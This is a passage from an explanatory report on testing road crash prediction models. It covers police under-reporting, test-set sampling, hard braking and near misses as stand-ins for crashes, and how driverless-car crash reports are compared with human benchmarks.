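A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often crashes happen. For example, crashes should happen in about 5 percent of the road-weeks to which it gives a 5 percent chance of a crash. Suppose the model's probabilities are correct and average 2 percent. If police record half the crashes, the records show a crash in only 1 percent of road-weeks, so the model's probabilities look twice as high as they should be. A developer who recalibrates the model to the records will halve its probabilities and make them too low.

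Many researchers also report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen crash case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crash case, so random guessing gives 50 percent. Random under-reporting hardly affects it. In the example, an AUROC of 90 percent would be measured as 89.6 percent. But if reporting varies by type of road, AUROC can mislead in the same way as recall.

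### Treating every unreported road-week as safe

If police record a random half of the crashes, 9,900 road-weeks have no crash on record, but 100 of them (1 percent) do have a crash. These errors are concentrated where crashes are most likely, which is also where a good model predicts them. As a result, 60 of the model's 340 apparent false alarms (18 percent) are real crashes that police did not record.

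A developer should label cases without a police report "no recorded crash" instead of "safe", and describe the measured precision as the share of flags with a police report. Dividing that share by the reporting rate among the flagged cases gives an estimate of the actual precision. For example, if 15 percent of flags have a police report and police record half of the crashes among flagged cases, the estimate is 15 ÷ 0.5, or 30 percent.

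### Choosing non-crash cases that are too easy

The data for short-term risk models contain far more non-crash cases than crashes, so developers often keep every crash and only a sample of the rest. Moosavi, Samavatian and colleagues (2019), in *Accident Risk Prediction based on Heterogeneous Sparse Data*, kept 2 percent of the non-crash cases for six US cities. Sampling can make training easier, but if the developer samples the test set the same way, each false alarm on it corresponds to 50 on the full data. A model with 50 percent precision on that test set would have about 2 percent precision in use.

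Hébert, Guédon and colleagues (2019), in *High-Resolution Road Vehicle Collision Prediction for the City of Montreal*, built a model that predicts whether a given road segment will have a collision in a given hour. They trained it on four years of police records, tested it on the next two, and sampled 0.1 percent of the non-crash cases. On the test set, recall was 85 percent and precision 28 percent. But only 0.0058 percent of Montreal's segment-hours have a recorded collision, and they calculated that at that rate precision would be about 0.04 percent, or roughly one collision for every 2,600 flagged segment-hours. The model could still help a city compare risks, because a collision is about six times as likely in a flagged segment-hour as in an average one.

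Testing on an unsampled stream of events avoids the problem. *VZCrash* (2026) describes software that detects crashes from a vehicle's motion sensors. On the dataset's test set, the software's average precision, which summarizes precision across levels of recall, was 97.5 percent. On 735,000 real events, where non-crashes outnumbered crashes by 5,100 to 1, it was about 86 percent. The lower figure is still good, and it is more useful to a buyer.

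Sampling non-crash cases at random also makes the test easier than it looks, because most of them are quiet streets at quiet times. Suppose a model always ranks a crash above a quiet case, but ranks it above a busy road at rush hour only 60 percent of the time. The model's AUROC is 80 percent if half the non-crash cases are quiet, and 96 percent if nine in ten are.

In a study by Hébert and colleagues, a baseline that used only the number of earlier collisions on each road segment got an AUROC of 87.4 percent, compared with 91.8 percent for their best model. Most of the model's advantage over guessing could therefore come from data on where police had already recorded collisions. If police under-record collisions on the same street year after year, the input and the test data both understate its danger, and the model's score doesn't drop.

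A harder test compares each crash with crash-free hours on the same road, or on roads of the same type with similar traffic. This shows whether the model can do more than distinguish busy roads from quiet ones. The developer still needs a test set with the natural share of crashes to measure precision and calibration.

### Reporting accuracy when crashes are rare

In the example, the model classifies 120 crashes and 9,520 non-crashes correctly, for an accuracy of 96.4 percent. A model that never flags anything would be 98 percent accurate, or 99 percent when scored against records that include only half the crashes.

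Average error has the same weakness for crash counts. If road segments average 0.4 crashes each, a model that always predicts zero is off by only 0.4 crashes on average. A developer who reports accuracy or average error should also report the score of the simplest model.

### How few crashes there are to test on

In *Learning Multimodal Embeddings for Traffic Accident Prediction and Causal Estimation*, Zhang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2025) matched official crash records from six states to digital road maps. The last column of the table shows their crash counts divided by the number of road segments and the number of years.

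| State | Years | Recorded crashes | Segments | Crashes per segment per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 2002–2025 | 5,165,834 | 706,402 | 0.30 |
| Delaware | 2009–2024 | 533,112 | 116,196 | 0.29 |
| Maryland | 2015–2023 | 997,532 | 580,526 | 0.19 |
| Nevada | 2016–2025 | 376,252 | 292,674 | 0.13 |
| Iowa | 2014–2024 | 594,492 | 707,072 | 0.08 |
| Montana | 2016–2023 | 140,011 | 351,516 | 0.05 |

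The average Montana segment has one recorded crash in about 20 years. A two-way road may count as two segments, which would make it one crash in 10 years for the whole road. These averages include highways, but about three-quarters of the roads in the six states are residential, so a typical local street probably has even fewer crashes.

With so few crashes, a developer can't check the prediction for any single local street. Suppose a segment has 0.2 crashes a year, four times Montana's recorded average. Even if police record every crash, the segment has a 37 percent chance of having none in five years. If they record half, the chance of no recorded crashes is 61 percent.

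Even if the developer pools thousands of segments, the score's precision depends on how many recorded crashes they had. If a model catches 60 percent of the recorded crashes in a test set, the 95 percent margin of error is about 30 percentage points with 10 crashes, 10 points with 100 and 3 points with 1,000. The real margin is often wider, because one ice storm can cause dozens of crashes that the model catches or misses together.

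A developer can use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in a model's score. This involves drawing many random resamples of the test data, recalculating the score for each, and reporting the range that contains 95 percent of the results. Resampling whole weeks keeps crashes from the same storm together, and resampling whole roads does the same for crashes at the same place.

These intervals account for chance variation but not under-reporting. In the example where measured recall was 86 percent, the interval runs from about 78 to 91 percent, far above the actual recall of 60 percent.

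### How researchers tested four recent models

Four crash predictors from 2025 and 2026 show how these problems arise in practice. Two use language models to classify crash severity. One is TrafficSafe, from Zhao and colleagues. In *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee*, Saroj, Govindu and colleagues (2026) describe the other, which adapts a similar system developed on Washington and Illinois data. Zhang and colleagues combined road maps with satellite images to predict monthly crashes on each road segment. In *Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment*, Elallaf, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) used satellite images alone to estimate the risk of a fatal crash at places in Texas.

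| Study | Data | Test cases | Score | Under-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 58,903 crashes, Washington and Illinois | 15% of records; also two other states | Severity F1 of 0.644 in Washington | Not among the stated limitations |
| Saroj and colleagues | 20,000 of Tennessee's 624,392 crashes | Random 15% | 81.4% accuracy; fatal F1 of 0.174 | Not among the stated limitations |
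| Zhang and colleagues | Official crash records from six states | Later years; also other states | AUROC of about 90% | Official records serve as the truth |
| Elallaf and colleagues | 80,276 Texas locations | Locations from the same dataset | Precision 63%, recall 53% | An ethical concern, but not tested |

None of these scores accounts for crashes that police did not record.

The Tennessee accuracy of 81.4 percent is only 2.6 points higher than a model would get by labeling every crash "no apparent injury", which was correct for 2,363 of the 3,000 test crashes (78.8 percent). The test set contained only 10 fatal crashes. The model would get an F1-score of 0.174 for fatal crashes if, for example, it found 2 of them and wrongly labeled 11 other crashes as fatal. Its recall would then be 20 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 6 to 51 percent.

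Saroj and colleagues warn about this instability. They also trained and tested a model on equal numbers of crashes at each severity level, and its F1-score for fatal crashes was 0.659. They note that this score is not comparable with the first, because fatal crashes made up a fifth of the second test set and 0.3 percent of the first. Holding out a random 15 percent of the whole state file would have given a test set with about 490 fatal crashes at their natural frequency.

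Zhao and colleagues also changed the mix of their test data, cutting the Washington test set from 2,428 records to 1,000 by removing no-injury crashes. This stops a model from scoring well by always predicting no injury. But police already miss a large share of no-injury crashes, so removing more makes the test set even less representative of the crashes that happen. It also leaves fewer chances for false alarms. The model's precision for fatal crashes in Illinois was over 95 percent when its confidence exceeded 60 percent, but that test set was also balanced, and precision could be lower on an ordinary year of reports.

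Zhang and colleagues used a stronger split, training on earlier years and testing on later ones. In Delaware, their best model had an overall AUROC of 96.4 percent, but only 80.0 percent on motorways, 79.0 percent on primary roads and 91.8 percent on residential streets. The overall figure is higher because it also includes comparisons between road types, such as a motorway and a cul-de-sac. These comparisons are easy, and also the most likely to be distorted by differences in reporting.

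Adding satellite images raised the average AUROC by 3.7 percent over models that used only the road network. The images may show hazards, such as a confusing junction, or dense neighborhoods where someone is more likely to call the police after a crash. A test on police records can't separate these two explanations.

Missing records are less of a concern for Elallaf and colleagues because they predict only fatal crashes. Their main difficulty is the share of places in their dataset that had a fatal crash, which was about 20 percent between 2010 and 2020. If the test set had the same share, their precision and recall imply that the model wrongly flagged about 8 percent of the places without a fatal crash. On a network where one place in 100 had a fatal crash, the same error rates would give a precision of about 6 percent. The model's probabilities would also be too high there, even if they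 were well calibrated on the dataset.

They suggest that an uncertain prediction could alert experts to places where crash data are missing. This seems doubtful, because they trained the model to predict low risk with high certainty wherever no fatal crash was on record. They also interpret some false alarms as genuine hazards, such as sharp turns, where no one has died yet. If that is right, later records should show more fatal crashes at the flagged places that had none up to 2020 than at the unflagged places.

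### When police records are good enough

A score based on police records can still be trustworthy if the reporting rate is about the same on all the roads in a test. Measured recall is then correct apart from random error, measured precision is too low by a known factor, and the better of two models tends to score higher. A similar reporting rate is most plausible within a single police jurisdiction and severity class, such as injury crashes between cars in one city. It is less plausible if the test includes many cyclist or single-vehicle crashes, which police miss more often.

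Scoring a model on fatal crashes gives the best protection against under-reporting in countries such as the United States, where nearly all of them are recorded. If the model is good at ranking roads by where people later die, missing reports can't explain its success. But Tennessee had only 3,288 fatal crashes in three years. Including serious-injury crashes raises the number to 17,099, although officers often assign the serious-injury code wrongly.

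A developer can train a model on all police-reported crashes and test it on the severe ones. The International Transport Forum recommends that governments commission research on whether risk maps predict fatal and serious crashes, both between places and over time. A poor result would show that an agency should not use the map to prevent deaths. It would not prove that incomplete reporting caused the poor result, since severe crashes may happen in different places from minor ones.

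Police records are also the right test when the aim is to predict police work. A department deciding how many officers to put on duty on Friday night needs to know how many crashes they will attend, and collisions that nobody reports don't affect that number.

### A test procedure

For any broader claim, a developer can combine these precautions:

1. Split the data by time and place. Train on the earlier years, choose settings on the next year and test on the last. Leave some police jurisdictions out of training altogether, and report their results separately. Calculate inputs such as past crash counts without using the test years.
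2. Keep crashes and non-crashes in their natural proportions in the test set, or weight the sampled cases to restore them. Use the same test set for every model.
3. Compare the model with simple baselines, such as traffic volume multiplied by segment length, and the past crash count.
4. Give separate scores for each severity level, jurisdiction and main road type. State how many crashes each score rests on, and add a bootstrap interval.
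5. Recalculate the scores under a range of reporting rates.

In the last step, the developer divides the recorded crashes in each group by an assumed reporting rate. The table shows this calculation for the model that flagged 400 road-weeks. Police recorded 96 crashes in those road-weeks and 16 in the others.

| Assumed rate where flagged | Assumed rate elsewhere | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
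| 100% | 100% | 24% | 86% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 86% |
| 80% | 40% | 30% | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 40% | 80% | 60% | 92% |

Precision depends on the reporting rate among the flagged cases, while recall depends only on the ratio between the two rates. In practice, the developer will have estimates for groups such as injury crashes on arterials, not for flagged and unflagged cases. The developer can weight each recorded crash for its group's reporting rate, as in a severity model, and add up the weights of the crashes that the model caught and missed. The range of rates should come from outside evidence, such as linked ambulance records. (Tests that replace police reports with other signs of danger are a separate check.)

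The same calculation can show whether the records are good enough to choose between two models. In the earlier example, the arterial-only model had a measured recall of 64 percent, compared with 60 percent for the model that flagged both kinds of street. Its lead disappears if the reporting rate on arterials is more than a third higher than on residential streets. A difference that large is quite possible, so the developer should not choose the arterial-only model based on its score.

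## Testing a model against hard braking, near misses and other signs of risk

To find out whether the arterial-only model or its rival is better at finding crashes, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on police reports. One option is a surrogate measure, a non-crash event such as hard braking or a near miss used as a sign of crash risk. These events are far more common than crashes, and nobody has to report them. But they are useful only if roads with more of them also have more crashes.

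### What a surrogate measure has to do

In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (2010), Guo, Klauer and colleagues wrote that a surrogate for crashes should have the same or similar causes as crashes, and that its frequency should rise and fall with theirs. They tested near-crashes against both requirements using 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes from the 100-Car study. A near-crash was an event in which someone had to brake, swerve or accelerate sharply to avoid a collision.

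Crashes and near-crashes had about the same number of contributing factors, such as drowsiness or an icy road. The main difference was how drivers reacted. When the danger was the vehicle ahead, only 5 of the 14 drivers who crashed took evasive action, compared with all 377 who had a near-crash. Guo and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for studying risk factors, because the reaction affects only how the event ends. The difference matters more for hard-braking data, because a driver who is looking at a phone may hit the car in front without braking. A road with many distracted drivers could therefore have more crashes than its braking record suggests. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* also found a severe discrepancy in the 100-Car data for near-crashes in which the driver almost hit the vehicle ahead.

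Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes, about 23 percent more for each additional near-crash. But the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with congestion, road alignment and road surface condition. Suppose a congested road and a free-flowing road each have 10 crashes in a year, but the congested road has 200 near-crashes and the free-flowing road has 50. Comparing them by near-crashes would make the congested road look four times as dangerous.

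Adding near-crashes to the crash data made the estimated effect of each risk factor more precise but smaller. A developer can therefore use near-crashes to identify hazards, but may underestimate how dangerous those hazards are.

*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated 2,000 near-crashes from a larger in-car study. It supports using near-crashes to study high- and moderate-severity events but calls for more work on extreme crashes. Police records are most complete for extreme crashes, so near-crash data and police records partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

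### Google's study of hard braking

In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) tested hard braking as a surrogate on a much larger scale. Most of them work at Google, which collects wheel speeds from cars that use its Android Auto software for navigation. In *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, Arora and Li (2026) define hard braking as slowing at more than 3 meters per second squared, or about 7 mph in one second.

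The researchers compared braking events from September 2025 with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. They divided the number of braking events on each segment by the distance that cars with the software had driven there. They then added the logarithm of this rate to the standard count model, along with road type, number of lanes, ramps and curvature.

| | California | Virginia |
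|---|---|---|
| Segments | 100,102 | 65,518 |
| Police-reported crashes | 1,309,059 | 428,046 |
| Share of those crashes on controlled-access highways | 72% | 40% |
| Coefficient on log braking rate | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Standard error | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Increase in crash rate if braking rate doubles | 1.4% | 17% |

The last row assumes that the researchers used natural logarithms. Both coefficients are statistically significant, but California's is very small. A tenfold increase in hard braking would be associated with about 5 percent more crashes in California, compared with 70 percent more in Virginia.

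Braking events occurred on 18 times as many segments as crashes did. This seems to compare one month of braking with one month of crashes, so the advantage would be smaller over ten years. Segments with no braking events had a slightly higher crash rate than those with the lowest positive braking rates, which Li and colleagues attribute to too little traffic to observe any events. A lack of hard braking on a quiet street is therefore weak evidence that the street is safe.

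Arora and Li illustrate the method with a freeway merge near San Francisco that had a crash about every six weeks for a decade. Its hard-braking rate was about 70 times the average for California freeways and ranked in the top 1 percent of all segments. But the researchers appear to have chosen this site because of its crash record. The example doesn't show how many of the other segments in the top 1 percent, roughly 1,000 in California, also have unusually many crashes. The model's coefficient implies only about 9 percent more crashes for 70 times as much hard braking.

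Li and colleagues acknowledge that the braking and crash data come from different periods, so the comparison can only detect influences that stay fairly stable, such as road layout. They also dropped segments with no length or traffic data, which may have removed some of the roads with the poorest records. Nearly all the crashes happened before the braking, although the paper calls braking a "leading" indicator. A stronger test would use one year's braking to predict the next year's crashes, and check whether adding braking data improves a model that already uses past crash counts.

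### Judging the surrogate by police data

This kind of validation is circular. Researchers want surrogates because police data are incomplete, but they judge the surrogates by how well they match police data.

In the earlier example, the arterial had 100 crashes and 50 police reports, while the cycling street had 80 crashes and 16 reports. A perfect surrogate would show 1.25 times as much risk on the arterial as on the cycling street. It would look like a poor measure when compared with the police reports, which show 3.1 times as many crashes on the arterial. A worse surrogate that, like the police reports, missed danger to cyclists might match those reports better.

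Differences in reporting could also explain part of the gap between California and Virginia, though this is an inference. Li and colleagues instead suggest differences in traffic, roads and driving habits. The coefficient on braking, like that on any road feature, reflects both its link with crashes and its link with the share of crashes recorded. For reporting to explain the whole gap, the share recorded in California would have to fall by about 14 percent each time the braking rate doubled, relative to any change in Virginia's share.

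Crash reporting could plausibly be somewhat less complete where hard braking is more common. California's Highway Patrol keeps the state's crash records and also patrols the freeways, so minor crashes there may be more likely to reach the state file than those handled by local police. California's average recorded crash rate was 2.4 times Virginia's on controlled-access highways, but the two states' rates were within 16 percent of each other on the other three types of road. California's freeways may really be more dangerous, though, and the model already adjusts for road type. To bias the model's results, reporting would have to vary with braking among roads of the same type, for example because dense cities have both more sudden stops and less complete records.

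Refitting the model to injury crashes alone would help test this, because police miss fewer of them. If the two coefficients moved closer together, reporting would be a likely cause of the gap. If they stayed far apart, a developer should assume that hard braking means different things in different states.

### When hard braking means different things

Other studies also find a positive association between hard braking and crashes. *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* compared connected-vehicle data with about 45,000 police-reported crashes on New Jersey interstates in the second half of 2024. Each additional braking event on a one-mile segment was associated with about 1 percent more crashes. Because these are counts rather than rates, and busier segments tend to have more braking events and more crashes, the result depends on how well the model adjusts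 for traffic.

The association between hard braking and crashes varies by road type and time of day. Joshi, Bamney and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Suitability of Vehicle Telematics Data as a Surrogate Safety Measure*, found a significantly larger coefficient on freeways than on other roads. The ratio of hard-braking events to crashes also differed between peak hours, off-peak hours and night. A developer who tests a short-term risk model against hard braking could therefore misjudge its predictions for 3 a.m., even if hard braking tracks crashes well at rush hour.

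Where a driver brakes also matters. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison at eight junctions with traffic lights, where rear-end crashes were strongly associated with hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line. Drivers who brake that far back may have met an unexpected queue, while those who stop sharply at the line may just be reacting to a changing light.

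There is no standard threshold for hard braking either.

| Data | Threshold | Approximate speed lost in one second |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey interstates | 0.2 g | 4 mph |
| Google | 3 m/s² | 7 mph |
| Milan (lowest of four classes) | 3.5 m/s² | 8 mph |
| New South Wales | 0.6 g | 13 mph |

Thresholds can also change within one dataset. *Connected Vehicle Trajectory Data to Screen Network for Hard-Braking…* (2025) cites a figure of about 147 hard-braking events for every crash in a work zone, but warns of subtle changes in acceleration thresholds since that figure was produced. Such changes can alter the number of hard-braking events recorded, just as a new reporting threshold can alter the number of crashes recorded. A developer should ask the data provider for the threshold, the date of any change to it, and the number of vehicles sending data each month.

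### Models that predict harsh driving instead of crashes

Some researchers avoid police data by having the model predict harsh driving instead of crashes. *The Harsh Truth* (La Grotteria, Santi and colleagues, 2026) matched 3.4 million harsh braking and acceleration events from insurers' in-car devices to 24,673 road segments in Milan, and added traffic data and features extracted from street photographs. Streets with painted cycle lanes had harshness scores 19.5 percent higher than streets with physically separated cycle paths, after adjusting for traffic, speed limit, lanes and width.

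This is evidence about how people drive beside cycle lanes. It doesn't show that separated paths reduce injuries to cyclists by a similar amount, because the outcome doesn't include crashes and the devices are in motor vehicles. A driver who turns across a cyclist without noticing may not brake. The adjustment for traffic also relies on the number of vehicles sending data to TomTom, and in Leeds their share of traffic varied between roads.

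Mihăiţă, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Road Safety Intervention in Australia*, forecast the next day's count of harsh events in each local council area, mostly in New South Wales. Their data came from more than 700,000 vehicles in 2020 and 2021. A simple time-series model had an average error of 162 events a day, about the same as the best neural network's. The researchers did not divide the counts by traffic, so the areas they identify as most dangerous may just be the busiest. They also removed the most forceful 1 percent of events as possible measurement errors, but some of those events could have been crashes.

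They defend the measure by citing an earlier study that divided Sydney into a 400-meter grid. The spatial correlation between near misses and recorded crashes was 0.165, where 0 means no association, and 2,681 cells had many near misses but few crashes. Mihăiţă and colleagues interpret those cells as places with hidden danger. Some may be dangerous, and others may have had crashes that nobody reported. But a cell full of traffic lights, where drivers often brake sharply at low speed, would show the same pattern. The weak correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so an engineer should visit a sample of the cells before the city spends money on them.

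### Phone data and the tools that companies sell

Cambridge Mobile Telematics, whose apps supplied the crash data for the IIHS study of phone use, also sells a tool called StreetVision to highway agencies. It maps hard braking, speeding and phone use by about 55 million drivers, most of whom share their data in return for insurance discounts, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). Agencies in New Mexico, Massachusetts, Ohio and Texas use the tool. In March 2026, the company announced that it had added federal and state crash records to StreetVision (Cambridge Mobile Telematics, 2026).

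The company describes StreetVision as a platform that "predicts and prevents crashes", but the published successes are changes in how people drive, not reductions in crashes. After Flagstaff, Arizona, replaced traffic lights with a roundabout, hard braking at the junction fell by 24.5 percent and phone distraction by 14 percent. These figures are useful early feedback, but a roundabout removes the red lights that make drivers stop suddenly, so the ratio of hard braking to crashes may have changed too. Only later crash data can show how many crashes the roundabout prevented.

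The strongest evidence behind these tools is about drivers rather than roads. A 2025 report by the association of state highway safety offices, produced with the company (GHSA, 2025), cites insurance filings in which the drivers who braked hard most often had expected losses 103 percent higher than those who did so least. Insurers test such figures carefully because they use them to set prices. But a driver who brakes hard everywhere may be following too closely, whereas hard braking by everyone on one road may only mean that a traffic light is badly timed. Arora and Li likewise say their results for roads support no conclusions about drivers.

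Phones and in-car sensors can also detect actual crashes. This is better for testing a model than counting hard braking, because each event is a crash with a time and a place, whether or not anyone called the police. But detection can produce false alarms, and it misses drivers who don't have the software and impacts too gentle to register, which may include collisions with pedestrians.

### What each source can and cannot detect

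| Source | What it records well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Sudden stops on busy roads | Drivers who never braked; quiet streets |
| Crash detection by phone or car | Forceful impacts, with time and place | Gentle impacts; drivers without the software |
| Video near misses | Close encounters, including with pedestrians and cyclists | Everywhere without a camera |
| Insurance claims | Damage that someone wants paid for | Uninsured drivers; often the exact location |
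| In-car cameras | What the driver did beforehand | Almost all drivers, because studies are small |

Video is the most promising of these for pedestrians and cyclists, who don't need to carry a device. But its value as a test is still uncertain. *Evaluation of Near-Miss Crashes Using a Video-Based Tool* (2023) tried a commercial system at two junctions in Kansas for two weeks, which gave far too little data to compare with crash counts. Oregon's *Evaluation of the relationship between near misses and crash outcomes at intersections* (2026) was still under way in March 2026.

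In-car studies give the most detail but define a crash very broadly. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024) describes four levels of crash, from those that injure someone or require a tow down to a tire clipping a curb. The second level begins at about $1,500 of damage. A developer comparing these data with police records should use only the top two levels. Near-crashes are harder to grade because there is no damage to measure and drivers often brake more sharply than necessary.

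### From near misses to crash counts

A count of near misses can help rank junctions, but it does not give the number of crashes. Researchers estimate that number from near misses using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating the chance of events more extreme than those observed.

They start with time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. For each encounter they take the lowest value, and they keep only encounters below a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds. They then fit a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to how far below the threshold these encounters fall, and extend it to zero seconds, which means a collision:

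chance that a close encounter is a crash = (1 + *ξd* ÷ *σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *d* is the threshold in seconds, *σ* describes how widely the values spread, and *ξ* is the shape, which controls how quickly encounters become rarer as they get closer. Multiplying this chance by the number of close encounters in a year gives the expected number of crashes that year.

The result can be very sensitive to the shape parameter, *ξ*. Suppose a junction has 40 encounters a day below 1.5 seconds, and *σ* is 0.4. If *ξ* is −0.20, about one encounter in 1,000 is a crash, or 14 crashes a year. If *ξ* is −0.25, the estimate falls to 0.2 crashes a year. With 300 encounters to fit, the standard error of *ξ* would be about 0.05, so the data could not reliably distinguish the two values.

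*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) applied the method to simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds. The vehicles were controlled by a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. The researchers simulated the morning rush hour five times at each junction. When they fitted each hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95 percent intervals for the police-recorded crash rates, compared with three when they pooled the hours.

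This is a weak test, because police had recorded only 17 crashes at the five junctions in three years and the intervals are very wide. Predicting 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five. The calculation also treats every hour of the year as rush hour, which makes the predictions too high. The printed formula leaves out the number of close encounters, which would make the predictions too low, and the published parameters suggest that the results leave it out as well. The agreement may therefore be partly luck.

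Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung used near-collisions from 250,000 kilometers of test driving and got a reasonable match with statistics on rear-end crashes. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* reports a promising relationship between estimates from video and recorded crashes, but with a large variance, and suggests that a site needs a few weeks of observation. *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (2024) found that performance also varied with the measure of closeness. A developer should repeat the calculation with several thresholds and measures, and use the results to rank junctions only if the ranking changes little.

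### Learning from crashes that did not happen

*Simulating the Unseen*, the 2025 paper that criticized deep-learning models for relying on police reports, argues that crashes are so rare and random that a model trained on them alone will always have too little data. It therefore proposes also training models on simulated crashes and near misses that could plausibly have happened.

Under this proposal, generative models would create dangerous scenes and a range of drivers, including distracted and aggressive drivers. Researchers would run the scenes in a detailed simulation of real roads and make small changes, such as a wetter surface or a slower reaction, to see when a near miss becomes a crash. This could help compare designs for an unbuilt junction, which crash records cannot do.

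But the simulator needs validation too. Existing simulators vary conditions such as grip and visibility independently, according to the paper, so they can miss dangerous combinations. The errors can be large. In the Leeds study, the same simulations that produced plausible near misses produced no crashes at three junctions in five simulated hours, one at a fourth and 27 at the fifth. That scales up to 47,304 crashes a year at the fifth junction, where police had recorded fewer than three a year. Liu and colleagues suggest that the driving model had seen too few real crashes to learn how they happen.

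The proposed remedy brings back the problem of under-reporting. The paper recommends discarding simulated events until their frequency matches recorded crash counts, and checking whether the simulated danger spots match historical hotspots. If a simulator correctly produced 80 crashes on the cycling street, this adjustment would cut them to the 16 in the police data. The paper also proposes selecting near misses for training by the crash probability a model assigns them, so dangers the model underestimates might never enter the training data. Simulated crashes can add variety to the training data, but for testing a model they are only as good as the real-world evidence behind the simulator.

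### Combining sources with different errors

If every source is imperfect, the developer should choose sources that fail for different reasons. Police reports depend on someone calling the police, claims on someone wanting money, and hard-braking records on a driver reacting. A street that stands out in all three is probably dangerous, because none of these failures alone would explain the result. Agreement between sources that miss the same dangers is much weaker evidence. For instance, police reports and hard-braking records could both miss a path where cyclists slip on ice.

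With three sources, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is without treating any of them as the truth. Epidemiologists call this the method of triads. If the sources' errors are unrelated, then for sources A, B and C:

(correlation of A with true risk)² = (*r*AB × *r*AC) ÷ *r*BC

Suppose that across a city's streets, police reports correlate at 0.4 with hard braking and 0.5 with ambulance calls, and hard braking and ambulance calls correlate at 0.4. The squared correlation of police reports with true risk is then (0.4 × 0.5) ÷ 0.4, or 0.5, so the correlation is about 0.71. The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.57 for hard braking.

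The method fails if two sources share an error. If residents of some neighborhoods avoid calling both the police and an ambulance, police and ambulance records will correlate too strongly. Both will then look more reliable than they are, and hard braking will look less reliable than it is. All three measures should also be rates per vehicle-mile, or heavy traffic alone will make them correlate.

A developer should score the model against each source separately, because merging the sources into a single danger score hides where they disagree. At least one source should also be kept out of training. A model that uses hard braking as an input will predict hard braking well, so claims or ambulance calls are a fairer test of it. Separate scores also help in choosing between the two models at the start of this section. If the arterial-only model leads on police reports but trails on both claims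 and ambulance calls, its lead probably comes from patterns in police reporting.

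## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Waymo says that its driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers do. Checking this claim requires crash rates for both the cars and human drivers in the same places. The human rate, called the benchmark crash rate, usually comes from police data, which miss about half of all crashes. The rate for the cars comes from reports that companies must file with the federal government, and for years those reports covered almost any contact. Comparing the two rates directly can therefore make driverless cars look more dangerous than they are, and a careless correction for the difference can make them look safer than they are.

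### What companies have to report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes on public roads if an automated driving system was on during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects. Until June 2025, companies had to report any contact by a driverless car that caused, or allegedly caused, any property damage. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo estimates that 41 percent of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

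Companies also have more reason than drivers to report crashes. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that fails to report one can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

That amendment took effect on June 16, 2025, and introduced a damage threshold that applies to some minor crashes but not others.

| Crash involving a driverless car | Deadline for the report |
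|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Five days |
| Other crash with more than $1,000 of damage | 15th of the next month |
| $1,000 of damage or less, and the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month |
| $1,000 of damage or less, and another vehicle hit the driverless car | No report |

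A company must report a crash in which its driverless car hits a stopped car and causes $600 of damage, but not one in which another driver hits its stopped driverless car and causes the same damage. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it wanted to filter out crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary driverless car. This filter makes sense for finding defects, but it makes the data harder to use for crash rates. Automated vehicles were stopped in 58 percent of the 2021–2024 crashes that IIHS studied, so the number of reports could drop sharply after the amendment to the reporting rules with no change in safety.

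The new threshold doesn't fully match the rules for human drivers either. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies are still more likely than people to report every crash that qualifies. Driverless cars also carry expensive sensors, so a light impact can cause more than $1,000 of damage.

In its 2026 notice, NHTSA left the order unchanged and declined to make companies report their mileage. It said the order was not designed to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, which may give researchers another chance to ask for mileage.

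### How IIHS chose comparable crashes

For their July 2026 study, Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, often because two companies had reported the same crash, and removing them left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened under manual control or were not really crashes, and two more without a usable narrative, which left 736.

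The three researchers read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. At least two had to agree, and they discussed any case in which no two did. They considered the type of impact, the injuries and the likely reason for any tow, but did not rely on the repair cost. They counted every crash in which an airbag deployed as reportable. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers judged a police report unlikely.

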